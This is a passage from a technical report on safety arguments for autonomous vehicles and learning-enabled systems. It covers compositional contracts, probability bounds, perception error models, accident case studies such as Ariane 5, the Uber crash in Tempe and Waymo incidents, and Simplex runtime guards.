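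One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A radar that is accurate to half a metre for any vehicle at least 1 metre wide refines the original radar contract, so the carmaker can fit it without redoing the rest of the argument. Refinement can also remove detail. The composed contract for the whole car includes sensor readings and throttle commands, but regulators care only about the gap. The stopping calculation shows that the composed contract refines one about the gap. The gap contract holds with at least the same probability as the composed contract, because every run that satisfies the composed contract also satisfies the gap contract.

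McGeorge and Glomsrud recommend a separate module of the safety argument for each connection between components, showing that one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption. When a supplier changes a component, this module may be the only part of the argument that needs to be redone. Connections need this attention because two specifications can use the same words differently. If a roof-mounted sensor measures distance from the roof and the controller measures it from the bumper, the sensor's guarantee of "within 1 metre" does not satisfy the controller's assumption of "within 1 metre". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that interfaces specify units, coordinate systems, the period for which a reading is valid, and what happens when an observation is ambiguous.

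### The cost of each uncertain component

Most contracts for physical or learned components hold only with some probability. If two contracts hold with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they fail with probabilities 1 − *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₂. In the worst case the two failures never coincide, so the chance that at least one contract fails is the sum of the two. Both contracts therefore hold with probability at least

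1 − (1 − *p*₁) − (1 − *p*₂) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

The probability that at least one component fails is at most the sum of the components' failure probabilities. This is the union bound, and it holds however the failures depend on each other. For example, if perception is accurate on 95.59% of runs and the brakes perform on 99%, both do so on at least 94.59%. If the failures were independent, the figure would be 0.9559 × 0.99, or 94.63%, so assuming independence adds only 0.04 percentage points here. The assumption matters far more for redundant parts, where the system fails only if several parts fail together.

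The losses add up as the number of components grows:

| Uncertain components | Guaranteed system probability, each component at 0.999 | Same, if failures are independent | Needed from each component for a system at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.9995 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.99999 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.999999 |

With 1,000 such components the bound guarantees nothing at all.

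Splitting a system into parts can require many more test runs. Supporting a success probability of 0.999 for a whole system at 99.9% confidence takes about 6,900 runs without a failure. If engineers split the system into 100 components and test each one separately, every component needs about 690,000 runs, and the combined confidence still falls to about 90%. If they tested all the components in the same runs, they could check the system claim directly instead.

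Splitting a system into components brings no benefit by itself, so the benefit has to come from the evidence available for each component. If a component's assertion is proved, that component does not reduce confidence in the system claim. Engineers may also be able to test a part cheaply on its own, as with brakes on a test track, or keep using old evidence for parts that have not changed.

Engineers also have to combine the confidences. If two components each have a bound at 99.9% confidence and the evidence for them is independent, both bounds are correct with probability at least 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8%. Vin and colleagues assume independence and multiply. Two bounds that come from the same test runs are not independent, because an unlucky sample of easy scenes could make both components look better than they are. The union bound also applies to confidences and doesn't require independence.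 It gives 0.999 + 0.999 − 1, which is also 99.8%.

A flaw in the method is more serious than this kind of dependence. If both teams use a simulator with unrealistically clear air, both their confidence figures will be wrong, and no rule for combining them will fix that.

### When two components rely on each other

In the braking car, the assumptions run in one direction, from the sensors to the brakes, but other designs have loops. For example, the camera's supplier might guarantee accurate estimates as long as the gap stays above 5 metres, because closer vehicles fill the frame. The controller's designers might then guarantee that the gap stays above 5 metres as long as the estimates are accurate. Each contract satisfies the other's assumption, but the argument is circular.

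Induction over time can remove the circularity. If the gap is more than 5 metres at the start, the first estimate is accurate. The controller then acts correctly, so the gap is still more than 5 metres at the next step, which makes the next estimate accurate, and so on. For anything to go wrong, one component would have to fail first, and it would have broken its contract because its assumption was still true up to that point.

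*Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) considers networks of programs that communicate only by messages. It specifies each program by a pair of assertions and shows how to prove properties of the whole network. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) uses induction on the number of messages sent.

A contract of the form "if *A* then *G*" can count as satisfied even when the component's own error made *A* false. Suppose the camera gives a wrong estimate after 3 seconds, the car brakes late, and the gap falls below 5 metres after 4 seconds, which violates the camera's assumption. Because the assumption was false over the run as a whole, the contract still counts as satisfied. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) avoids this by requiring the guarantee to stay true for at least one step longer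 than the assumption. The camera would then have broken its contract at 3 seconds.

Even then, the induction works only for safety properties, in the technical sense of properties that can become false only at a definite moment. Abadi and Lamport illustrate the limit with two programs. One repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, and the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*. Both variables start at 0. Each program can guarantee that its variable is always 0 if the other's is, and together they keep both at 0. Each can also guarantee that its variable eventually becomes 1 if the other's does, but when the programs run together, neither variable ever becomes 1.

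Two driverless cars at a junction could get stuck in the same way. If each car's contract guarantees only that it will eventually move off if the other does, both contracts hold even if neither car ever moves. To show that the cars will move, an engineer needs a different argument, such as one based on a rule about who goes first.

A reviewer who distrusts circular arguments may be able to avoid them. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that, for the rules it defines, proofs with circular rules can be converted efficiently into proofs without them. Lamport's *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* questions whether splitting up a proof is usually worth the trouble. His objection is strongest when every part of the system can be described in the same mathematical language. Nobody can do that for a camera network, so its contract has to rest on tests, and the argument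 needs some way to combine those tests with proofs about the other parts.

### What ScenicProver gained from composition

ScenicProver, Vin and colleagues' tool, automates these rules. A program called Pacti works out most of the combined contracts, and people supply proofs in Lean where Pacti can't. Some of these proofs were difficult for the braking car. The final refinement, from the composed contract to the claim about the gap, involves products of variables and rounding to whole numbers, and no algorithm can settle every problem of that kind. The AI-written drone proofs took far less time than these hand-written ones, but the comparison is informal because the two examples differ and the researchers had already worked through one of them.

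The gain in the test results comes from a rule called weak merge. It applies when engineers have two contracts for the same component that cover different conditions. For the braking car, the first contract covers wide vehicles in clear air. The supplier guarantees and the proof about the median show that the perception system is accurate there. The second covers everything else, where the engineers have to test. If the first contract's assumption holds on a fraction *q* of runs, the merged contract holds with probability at least

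*q* × *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *p*₂

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in the two sets of conditions. With a proof, *p*₁ is 1.

The merged contract guarantees only that at least one of the two original guarantees holds. That is enough here because both guarantee the same accuracy. If one guaranteed an error of at most 1 metre and the other an error of at most 3 metres, the merged contract would guarantee only the 3-metre limit.

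ScenicProver draws random scenes and checks the weather and the width of the vehicle ahead. Both are fixed when the scene begins, so the tool can count a scene that the proof covers as a success without simulating it. It simulates only the other scenes.

The second study concerns a simulated drone that flies along a wall in the wind. The drone must stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and must approach either surface when it is too far away. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. The proof covers scenes with good satellite reception and light enough wind. It assumes that the sensors and the drone's response to commands meet their specifications in those conditions.

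Each method had eight hours of simulation:

| | Braking car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes that the proof covers | 35% | 53% |
| Baseline: runs counted | 3,594, with 220 failures | 1,752, with no failures |
| Baseline: lower bound on success | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Composition: runs counted | 5,519, with 197 failures | 3,718, with no failures |
| Composition: runs that needed simulation | 3,643 | 1,738 |
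| Composition: lower bound on success | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

For the braking car, composition gave a better bound in 15 minutes than the baseline did in eight hours.

Both methods in the drone example simulated about the same number of flights and saw no failures, but the proof let the second method count another 1,980. That roughly halved the upper limit on the failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%. The benefit grows with the share of scenes that the proof covers. The proof would have to cover more than 99.97% of scenes for the same eight hours of simulation to show fewer than one failure in a million flights.

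In the braking study, the baseline that Vin and colleagues describe as testing the system as a monolith tested only the perception system as one piece, then subtracted 1% for the brakes under the same assumed guarantee. The perception contract requires every estimate to be within 10 centimetres of the true distance while the car is behind another. A larger error at a safe distance breaks that contract without endangering anyone, so a direct test of the gap between the cars might have given a higher figure than either method.

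The two braking results are also hard to reconcile. The composed analysis puts the perception system's success rate at 95.59% or higher, but in the baseline test of the same perception contract on the same scenario, the rate was only 93.88%. At a true rate of 95.59%, about 158 of the 3,594 baseline runs should have failed, but 220 did. Chance would produce that many failures or more less than once in 100,000 attempts. The simulated radar and laser may sometimes have violated the guarantees that the proof assumes, or the two experiments may have differed in some other way. If the sensors did violate their guarantees, the 94.59% does not hold even for the simulated car.

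Neither study shows reliability close to what a real vehicle needs. A bound of 94.59% allows a failure in 1 in 18 runs, and 99.81% allows one in about 500 flights. The sensors are simulated, their guarantees don't come from real suppliers, and nobody has compared the results with a physical car or drone. The studies do show that a computer can combine proofs, tests and assumptions and keep track of what each conclusion depends on. Vin and colleagues leave a larger industrial case study to future work.

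### Replacing the camera network with its error rates

The union bound counts any broken contract as a system failure, so it is useless when a component is often wrong, even if the system can usually recover. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a method that allows for recovery.

An experimental Boeing system keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. With headings sorted into three groups, the network was right for only 70% of 11,108 test images. If errors were independent, a contract that required 20 correct headings in a row would hold in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs.

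The analysis has four steps:

1. Divide the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three: straight, left and right.
2. For each true position and heading, count how often the network reports each possible answer. When the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, for example, the network reports "straight" 67.5% of the time, "left" 30.4% and "right" 2.1%.
3. Build a model of the aircraft's motion and its controller, and replace the camera and network with a random draw from these error rates.
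4. Use a model checker to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees within a given number of steps.

The model can represent recovery from a wrong reading. If the aircraft is straight and on the line but the network reads it as pointing left, the controller turns it to the right and it drifts off the line. If the reading at the next step is correct, the controller straightens the aircraft again. Only certain sequences of wrong readings take it off the taxiway, and the model checker adds up their probabilities.

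The size of the model depends on the number of positions and headings, not on the size of the network, so the method would also work for a network with billions of parameters. Nobody has to specify which images show an aircraft that is off-centre. But the results depend on the test images being independent draws from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and on those conditions staying the same. The probabilities in step 2 are also only estimates. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but only for runs of up to four steps before reaching a two-hour limit.

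Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address another reason why such models can be too optimistic. If a table has one error rate for all vehicles between 20 and 30 metres away, the detector may do worse at 30 metres than that average suggests, which matters for a car that has to start braking at that distance. They replace each single rate with a range that allows for this variation and for limited data, and prove that the resulting model is conservative with high probability. In simulated emergency braking with a modern object detector, their estimates were conservative, while those from simpler models were not.

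Conditions where the system is used may also differ from those in the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore aims to measure how well a model's assumptions hold, so that the final guarantee can account for this uncertainty.

### Errors that last from frame to frame

Camera errors also tend to come in runs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car brakes too late if its camera misses the vehicle ahead in three successive frames, and that the camera misses it in 1% of frames overall. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in any three given frames is one in a million. If the camera works perfectly on 99% of drives but low sun blinds it throughout the other 1%, the chance is one in 100. The error rate per frame is the same in both cases, but three successive misses are 10,000 times more likely in the second.

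*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) found a large effect of this kind in the taxiing system. When the images were sorted by lighting, TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. The researchers then analysed 40 steps of taxiing, using separate error rates for bright and dark conditions. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead.

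| Lighting | Worst-case probability of straying too far from the centre line |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the original method, which pools all the images. It treats the lighting as if it could change at every step, but a dark taxiway usually stays dark. The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for dark conditions. An operator could use the separate figures to keep the system out of service in poor light.

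The same work also composes claims over time. Suppose a stretch of taxiing that begins with the aircraft well positioned fails with probability at most *ε*, and otherwise ends with the aircraft well positioned. Then the probability of a failure over *k* consecutive stretches is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)*ᵏ*, whatever order the lighting conditions come in. Each successful stretch satisfies the starting assumption of the next, much as one component's guarantee satisfies another's assumption. With an *ε* of 3%, the bound for ten stretches is about 26%.

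Separate tables help only with conditions that someone has identified and recorded. Within each lighting condition, the model still draws each frame's error independently, so it leaves out runs of errors such as those caused by a patch of glare that lasts for ten frames. *The missing link* (2021) addresses this explicitly in the safety argument. In its example, a car waiting to turn left repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, gets that vehicle's speed wrong and turns into its path. The hazard comes from a sequence of errors, but developers measure the detector one frame at a time. The argument therefore needs a formula that links single-frame performance to sequences of errors. The formula may have to be different in rain, which can cause several errors in a row.

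Engineers do not need such a formula if they test whole runs, as ScenicProver does, because a run with a long streak of errors counts as a failure. But the simulator has to reproduce those streaks. In the drone study, the simulation draws new measurement errors at every time step. Poor reception or strong wind can make errors more likely for a whole flight, but the simulation does not include faults such as a sensor sticking at a wrong value for several seconds.

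### Generating the argument from the design

An argument about how components combine also has to match how they are connected, which may change many times during development. Some tools therefore generate the argument from a model of the design. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool of the same name for aircraft systems. Engineers write general rules for when a claim holds, and the tool applies them to the components and connections in the model.

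One example of Resolute's use is a small drone whose motors must obey only commands that have passed through a decryption component. Under the rule for this claim, a component receives only decrypted commands if every connection into it either carries sensor data or comes from a component that meets the same condition. Resolute traces the connections back from the motor controller and prints the resulting argument, with a tick beside each claim it can prove. When the researchers added a safety controller that could bypass decryption, the same rules produced an argument with a failed claim at that point.

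For the braking car, a similar rule could require every throttle command to pass through the safety filter. If a designer later added a parking assistant with its own connection to the throttle, the argument would fail at the next check, before anyone had driven the car.

Resolute does not check whether the design model and the rules are correct. Under one of its rules, a program's memory counts as protected if the model lists seL4 as the operating system. If someone installs a different operating system on the real drone and does not update the model, Resolute will still mark the claim as satisfied.

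## How can a system fail when every component assertion is true?

Engineers distinguish component failures, in which a part does not do what it should, from system failures, in which every part works as specified but their interaction causes an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby class many of the worst recent disasters, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, as system failures or mixtures of the two.

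A safety argument built from contracts can miss a system failure in three ways. An assumption may be false, in which case the contract still holds but guarantees nothing. The guarantees may all hold without together implying the property that matters. The parts may also interact through something that no contract mentions, such as a shared radio frequency or a staff member who can answer only one question at a time.

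### A false assumption

A contract is vacuously true when it holds only because its assumption is false. Vacuous truth helps explain the loss of Ariane 5, a European Space Agency (ESA) rocket that broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence in June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a navigation unit whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large to fit.

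Engineers had examined this step and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The design amounted roughly to a contract that the unit would report the rocket's orientation correctly as long as those three variables stayed in range. On Ariane 5 one of them went out of range, so the unit's failure did not violate the contract.

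The calculation that overflowed served no purpose after lift-off. The specification nevertheless required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error, because its designers had random hardware faults in mind and expected a backup to take over. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. According to the board, the supplier was only following its specification, and as a result two healthy units were switched off.

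The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody checked the assumption against the new rocket. The board wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits. The assumption in a contract states those limits, but someone still has to check them against each new use.

Assumptions about people can fail in the same way. In the school-bus incident in Austin in January 2026, the Waymo stopped at first. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the remote assistant then answered "No" to the car's query, and the car drove on. If the car's contract was to obey the law provided that the assistant answered correctly, the car did not violate it, because the assistant's answer was wrong.

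Evidence for that assumption would have to cover the assistants' training and error rate. Senator Edward Markey (2026) reported after an investigation that robotaxi companies' standards and qualifications for these staff vary widely. It isn't clear how many of the school-bus incidents involved a wrong answer. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo's software fix, and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry in November 2026 to find out why.

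### Guarantees that do not add up

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did in that time:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
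|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

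The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. It reclassified the woman repeatedly as she walked across the road, so it kept treating her as a new object with no history. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

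At 1.2 seconds the software detected an emergency. By design, it then delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and did not alert the operator. After that second, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. The design did not allow hard braking only to lessen an impact, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

The car had enough room to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. At the car's speed of about 20 metres per second, stopping within those limits takes about 42 metres. The recorded speeds and distances put the car roughly 48 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision, and more than 100 metres away when the radar first detected her. A correct prediction at any time in those first three seconds would have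 been early enough.

The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. As contracts, its design might look like this:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | An object is within range | The software receives a detection |
| Path prediction | The object's classification stays the same | The predicted path takes account of its past movement |
| Planning | A predicted path crosses the car's path | The car changes its plan or starts its emergency procedure |

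All three assertions could have been true that night, but they do not imply that the car avoids people crossing the road. Nothing guarantees that the classification stays the same, and the rules for composing contracts would have left that assumption undischarged.

The Tempe crash fits this description only if no contract guaranteed correct classification. A contract guaranteeing that the car recognises pedestrians would have been false, so the crash would also have been a component failure. But the car could have predicted the pedestrian's path without classifying her correctly if it had kept her past positions. Uber made that change after the crash.

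### Interactions that no contract mentions

The Uber car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which system's command to use if both sent a braking command. Someone writing a contract for either system alone would have no reason to mention these problems.

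Engineers noticed this interaction and removed it, which also removed a layer of protection. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

With Volvo's system off, the operator was the main protection in an emergency, and she was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. People who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching carefully, an effect known as automation complacency. A contract for the operator that assumed constant attention would have needed evidence that operators stay attentive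 for hours.

Vehicles can also interact through the people who support them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that they have chosen the safest action. They got past more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the outage. However, so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

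Suppose, for example, that each car in a fleet of 800 asks one question an hour, and an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer. Ten assistants can answer 1,200 questions an hour, so cars rarely have to wait. During a power cut, each car has a new question after every ten minutes of driving. At 1,200 answers an hour, the assistants can then keep only 200 cars moving. The other 600 are stuck at any given time, each for about half an hour.

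Every car in this example could satisfy a contract to drive on safely once someone confirms, and every assistant could satisfy a contract to answer each question in 30 seconds. The delay depends on how many cars share the assistants and how many need help at once, so a test of a single car would not reveal it.

Waymo confirms that requests to remote staff contributed to the gridlock, but doesn't say how much. It mainly blames the scale of the outage, and gives no figures for how many of its cars stalled or how long they were stuck. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that lost communications might have cut the cars off from help, but Waymo mentions only the backlog of requests. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing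 such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

A contract can also leave out the needs of emergency crews. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. His letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison calls this a "functional insufficiency" and says that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases.

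A car that fails to recognise a flare has a perception problem, which an assertion about the camera could cover. But a car that stops in front of a fire engine may satisfy every contract about collisions, because none of them requires it to let the fire engine through. The letter gives no count of incidents and names no company, so the proportion of each kind is unknown. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) describes a Waymo in Dallas that partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building, which may be an example of the second kind. Crash statistics would not show the harm from such a delay.

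### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents however well people run them. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack in between. Complexity allows small failures to combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets the consequences spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, though they may be rare. He also warned that extra safety devices can add to the complexity.

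The cases above differ in how tightly coupled they were. At Tempe, the software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. In San Francisco, Waymo had time to pause its service and bring its cars back to their depots in stages.

Leveson accepts that interactions cause accidents but is more hopeful about preventing them. She regards safety as an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole system and can't be established by examining the parts separately. In her example, the same valve is safe in one plant and dangerous in another. She therefore treats safety as a matter of control. The system has to enforce constraints, such as a minimum gap between cars, and an accident happens when it doesn't.

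Her method for finding such gaps in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts first list the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including people and organisations. For each control action, they ask in which of four ways it could be unsafe, and work out what could cause that. Applied to two of the actions discussed here, the four questions might give:

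| How the action could be unsafe | The car applies its brakes | A remote assistant tells the car to go |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen when needed | The software predicts that a pedestrian will stay still | No assistant is free, and the car blocks a junction |
| It happens when it is dangerous | The car brakes hard on a clear motorway | A school bus is loading children |
| It happens too early, too late or out of order | The software holds back braking for one second | The answer arrives after the traffic has changed |
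| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release before the car has stopped | The car acts on the answer at the next junction as well |

An analyst who has read the accident reports can easily fill in this table, so the table is weak evidence that STPA would have prevented the accidents. Using STPA on systems before they fail gives better evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. They found hazards in both that nobody had recognised before, but their results don't show how many hazards STPA misses.

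Supporters of contracts can reply that these accidents show only that the contracts were incomplete. Each missing condition can be written down. Ariane's navigation unit needed a range of speeds, Uber's path prediction needed a stable classification, and Waymo's confirmation checks needed a limit on how many cars would request confirmation at once.

In several cases, engineers had considered the relevant point beforehand. The Ariane engineers had listed the conversion that failed, and Volvo and Uber knew that their systems conflicted. The Mars Polar Lander is the clearest example. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) describes how a team of more than 50 senior experts drew up a fault tree before the landing that included a false touchdown signal. The team had no concerns after the contractor described the software and its testing, but the software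 did not behave as intended. It kept the false signal from the unfolding legs and probably shut off the engines at a height of 40 metres. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) explains that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that brief false signals would do no harm. NASA adds that engineers did not repeat the full leg test after correcting the wiring. The board says that the software was "not properly implemented", which makes this sound more like a component failure than it was. A longer list of hazards would not have helped, because the team needed better evidence about a hazard already on the list.

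The counterargument is that nobody can know when the list is complete. A system of 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three that might interact. Even checking all of them would leave out the power company and the fire brigade, which aren't components. Bloomfield and Rushby say that systems often fail because their boundary was drawn too narrowly, and an analysis inside that boundary cannot show that it is too narrow.

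Engineers can roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and a second team, working separately, finds 50, including 25 of the first team's 40. The second team therefore found 62.5% of the first team's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 80 in total. The teams found 65 between them, so about 15 remain. But both teams tend to find the hazards that are easiest to find, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If both teams left the fire brigade out of their diagrams, their lists could match exactly, and the estimate would then be that no hazards remain, even though both teams had missed the ones involving the fire brigade.

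This rejoinder is right that hazard analysis cannot prove its own completeness, so a safety argument should not claim that no unknown interaction exists. This does not mean that the accident rate must be high. Perrow counted aircraft among his complex and tightly coupled systems, yet fatal airline accidents have become very rare. His theory predicts that accidents will happen eventually but not how often, so a regulator cannot use it to decide whether a particular system is safe enough.

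Leveson's point is also compatible with arguments from components. The gap between the braking car and the vehicle ahead is an emergent property, and the stopping calculation derived it from claims about the sensors, controller and brakes, together with a model of how the car moves. Such a derivation covers the interactions in the model. Leveson establishes that, without that model, the reliability of the parts is little evidence that the system is safe.

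Other evidence has to address the interactions that the model leaves out. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for tests of the complete system with as much real equipment as possible. Before the Ariane launch, engineers simulated many flights, but with software stand-ins for the navigation units. A test that fed the real unit simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. The board also recommended that only the software functions that are needed should run in flight. This reduces the number of interactions, including ones nobody has thought of.

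Whole-system tests can also miss problems, because someone has to choose which situations to test. NHTSA is developing tests of "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), and Morrison wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle meets the requirements. Such a standard could include a test of how one car handles one dark traffic light. Waymo's cars would probably have passed that test, and the backlog in San Francisco would still have happened.

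## Can guards and redundancy make up for an untrusted component?

Suppose a carmaker wants a neural network to control a car's braking, but nobody can show that the network will always brake in time. The carmaker could add a guard, a simpler component that checks the network's commands during the drive and steps in when one would be dangerous. The carmaker could also add a second channel that does the network's job in a different way, so that the car is in danger only if both fail at once.

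### How a simple controller can protect a complex one

The best-known design for a guard is the Simplex architecture. It has an unverified advanced controller, a verified simple controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

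The decision module has to act before anything has gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Engineers therefore work out which states are recoverable, meaning the simple controller could still keep the system safe from that point.

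In the braking car, the simple controller does nothing but brake fully. Leaving out sensor error, a car with gap *d* and speed *v* is in a recoverable state if it would stop at least 2 metres short of a stationary vehicle:

*d* − *v*²/16 ≥ 2

The decision module then repeats four steps, say ten times a second:

1. Read the network's latest command.
2. Calculate the gap and speed a tenth of a second later if the car follows that command.
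3. If that state is recoverable, pass the command on.
4. If it is not, brake fully instead.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a parked van, and the network keeps commanding a constant speed. The next gap would be 28 metres and the car needs 27, so the decision module allows the command. At the following check, the same command would reduce the gap to 26 metres, so the decision module brakes and the car stops 3 metres from the van.

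This works whatever the network does. A command gets through only if it leads to a recoverable state, and full braking keeps the car in a recoverable state because *d* − *v*²/16 is the invariant from the earlier braking proof. If the car starts in a recoverable state, it therefore never leaves one. The claim that it will not hit a stationary vehicle now rests on these assertions:

| Part | Assertion |
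|---|---|
| Sensors | The distance and speed estimates are within a stated error |
| Brakes | Full braking slows the car by at least 8 metres per second every second |
| Decision module | It checks every command in time and passes on only those that lead to recoverable states |
| Simple controller | It orders full braking whenever it is in control |
| Starting condition | The car is in a recoverable state when the vehicle ahead comes into view |

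None of them concerns the network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat this verification when they change the advanced controller. A carmaker could retrain the network every week without weakening this part of the argument, whereas each retraining would cast doubt on a record of test miles. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) applies the same idea to contracts between components, so that an uncertified controller can run while guards enforce the guarantees the other components rely on.

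Designers also have to decide when the network gets control back. If this happens as soon as its commands pass the check again, the car may switch rapidly between full braking and normal driving. They can instead keep the simple controller in charge until a separate condition holds, such as the car having stopped.

Identifying the recoverable states takes one line of algebra for the braking car, but it can be the hardest part of the design for an aircraft or a walking robot. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still names it as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. Engineers can calculate a set of recoverable states in advance, but for complicated systems they usually find only a set that is much too small, so the guard intervenes when it doesn't need to. They can also have the system simulate the simple controller's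 manoeuvre before each decision and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as at rest. The simulation can be no more accurate than its model of the vehicle, and small errors grow as it runs further ahead.

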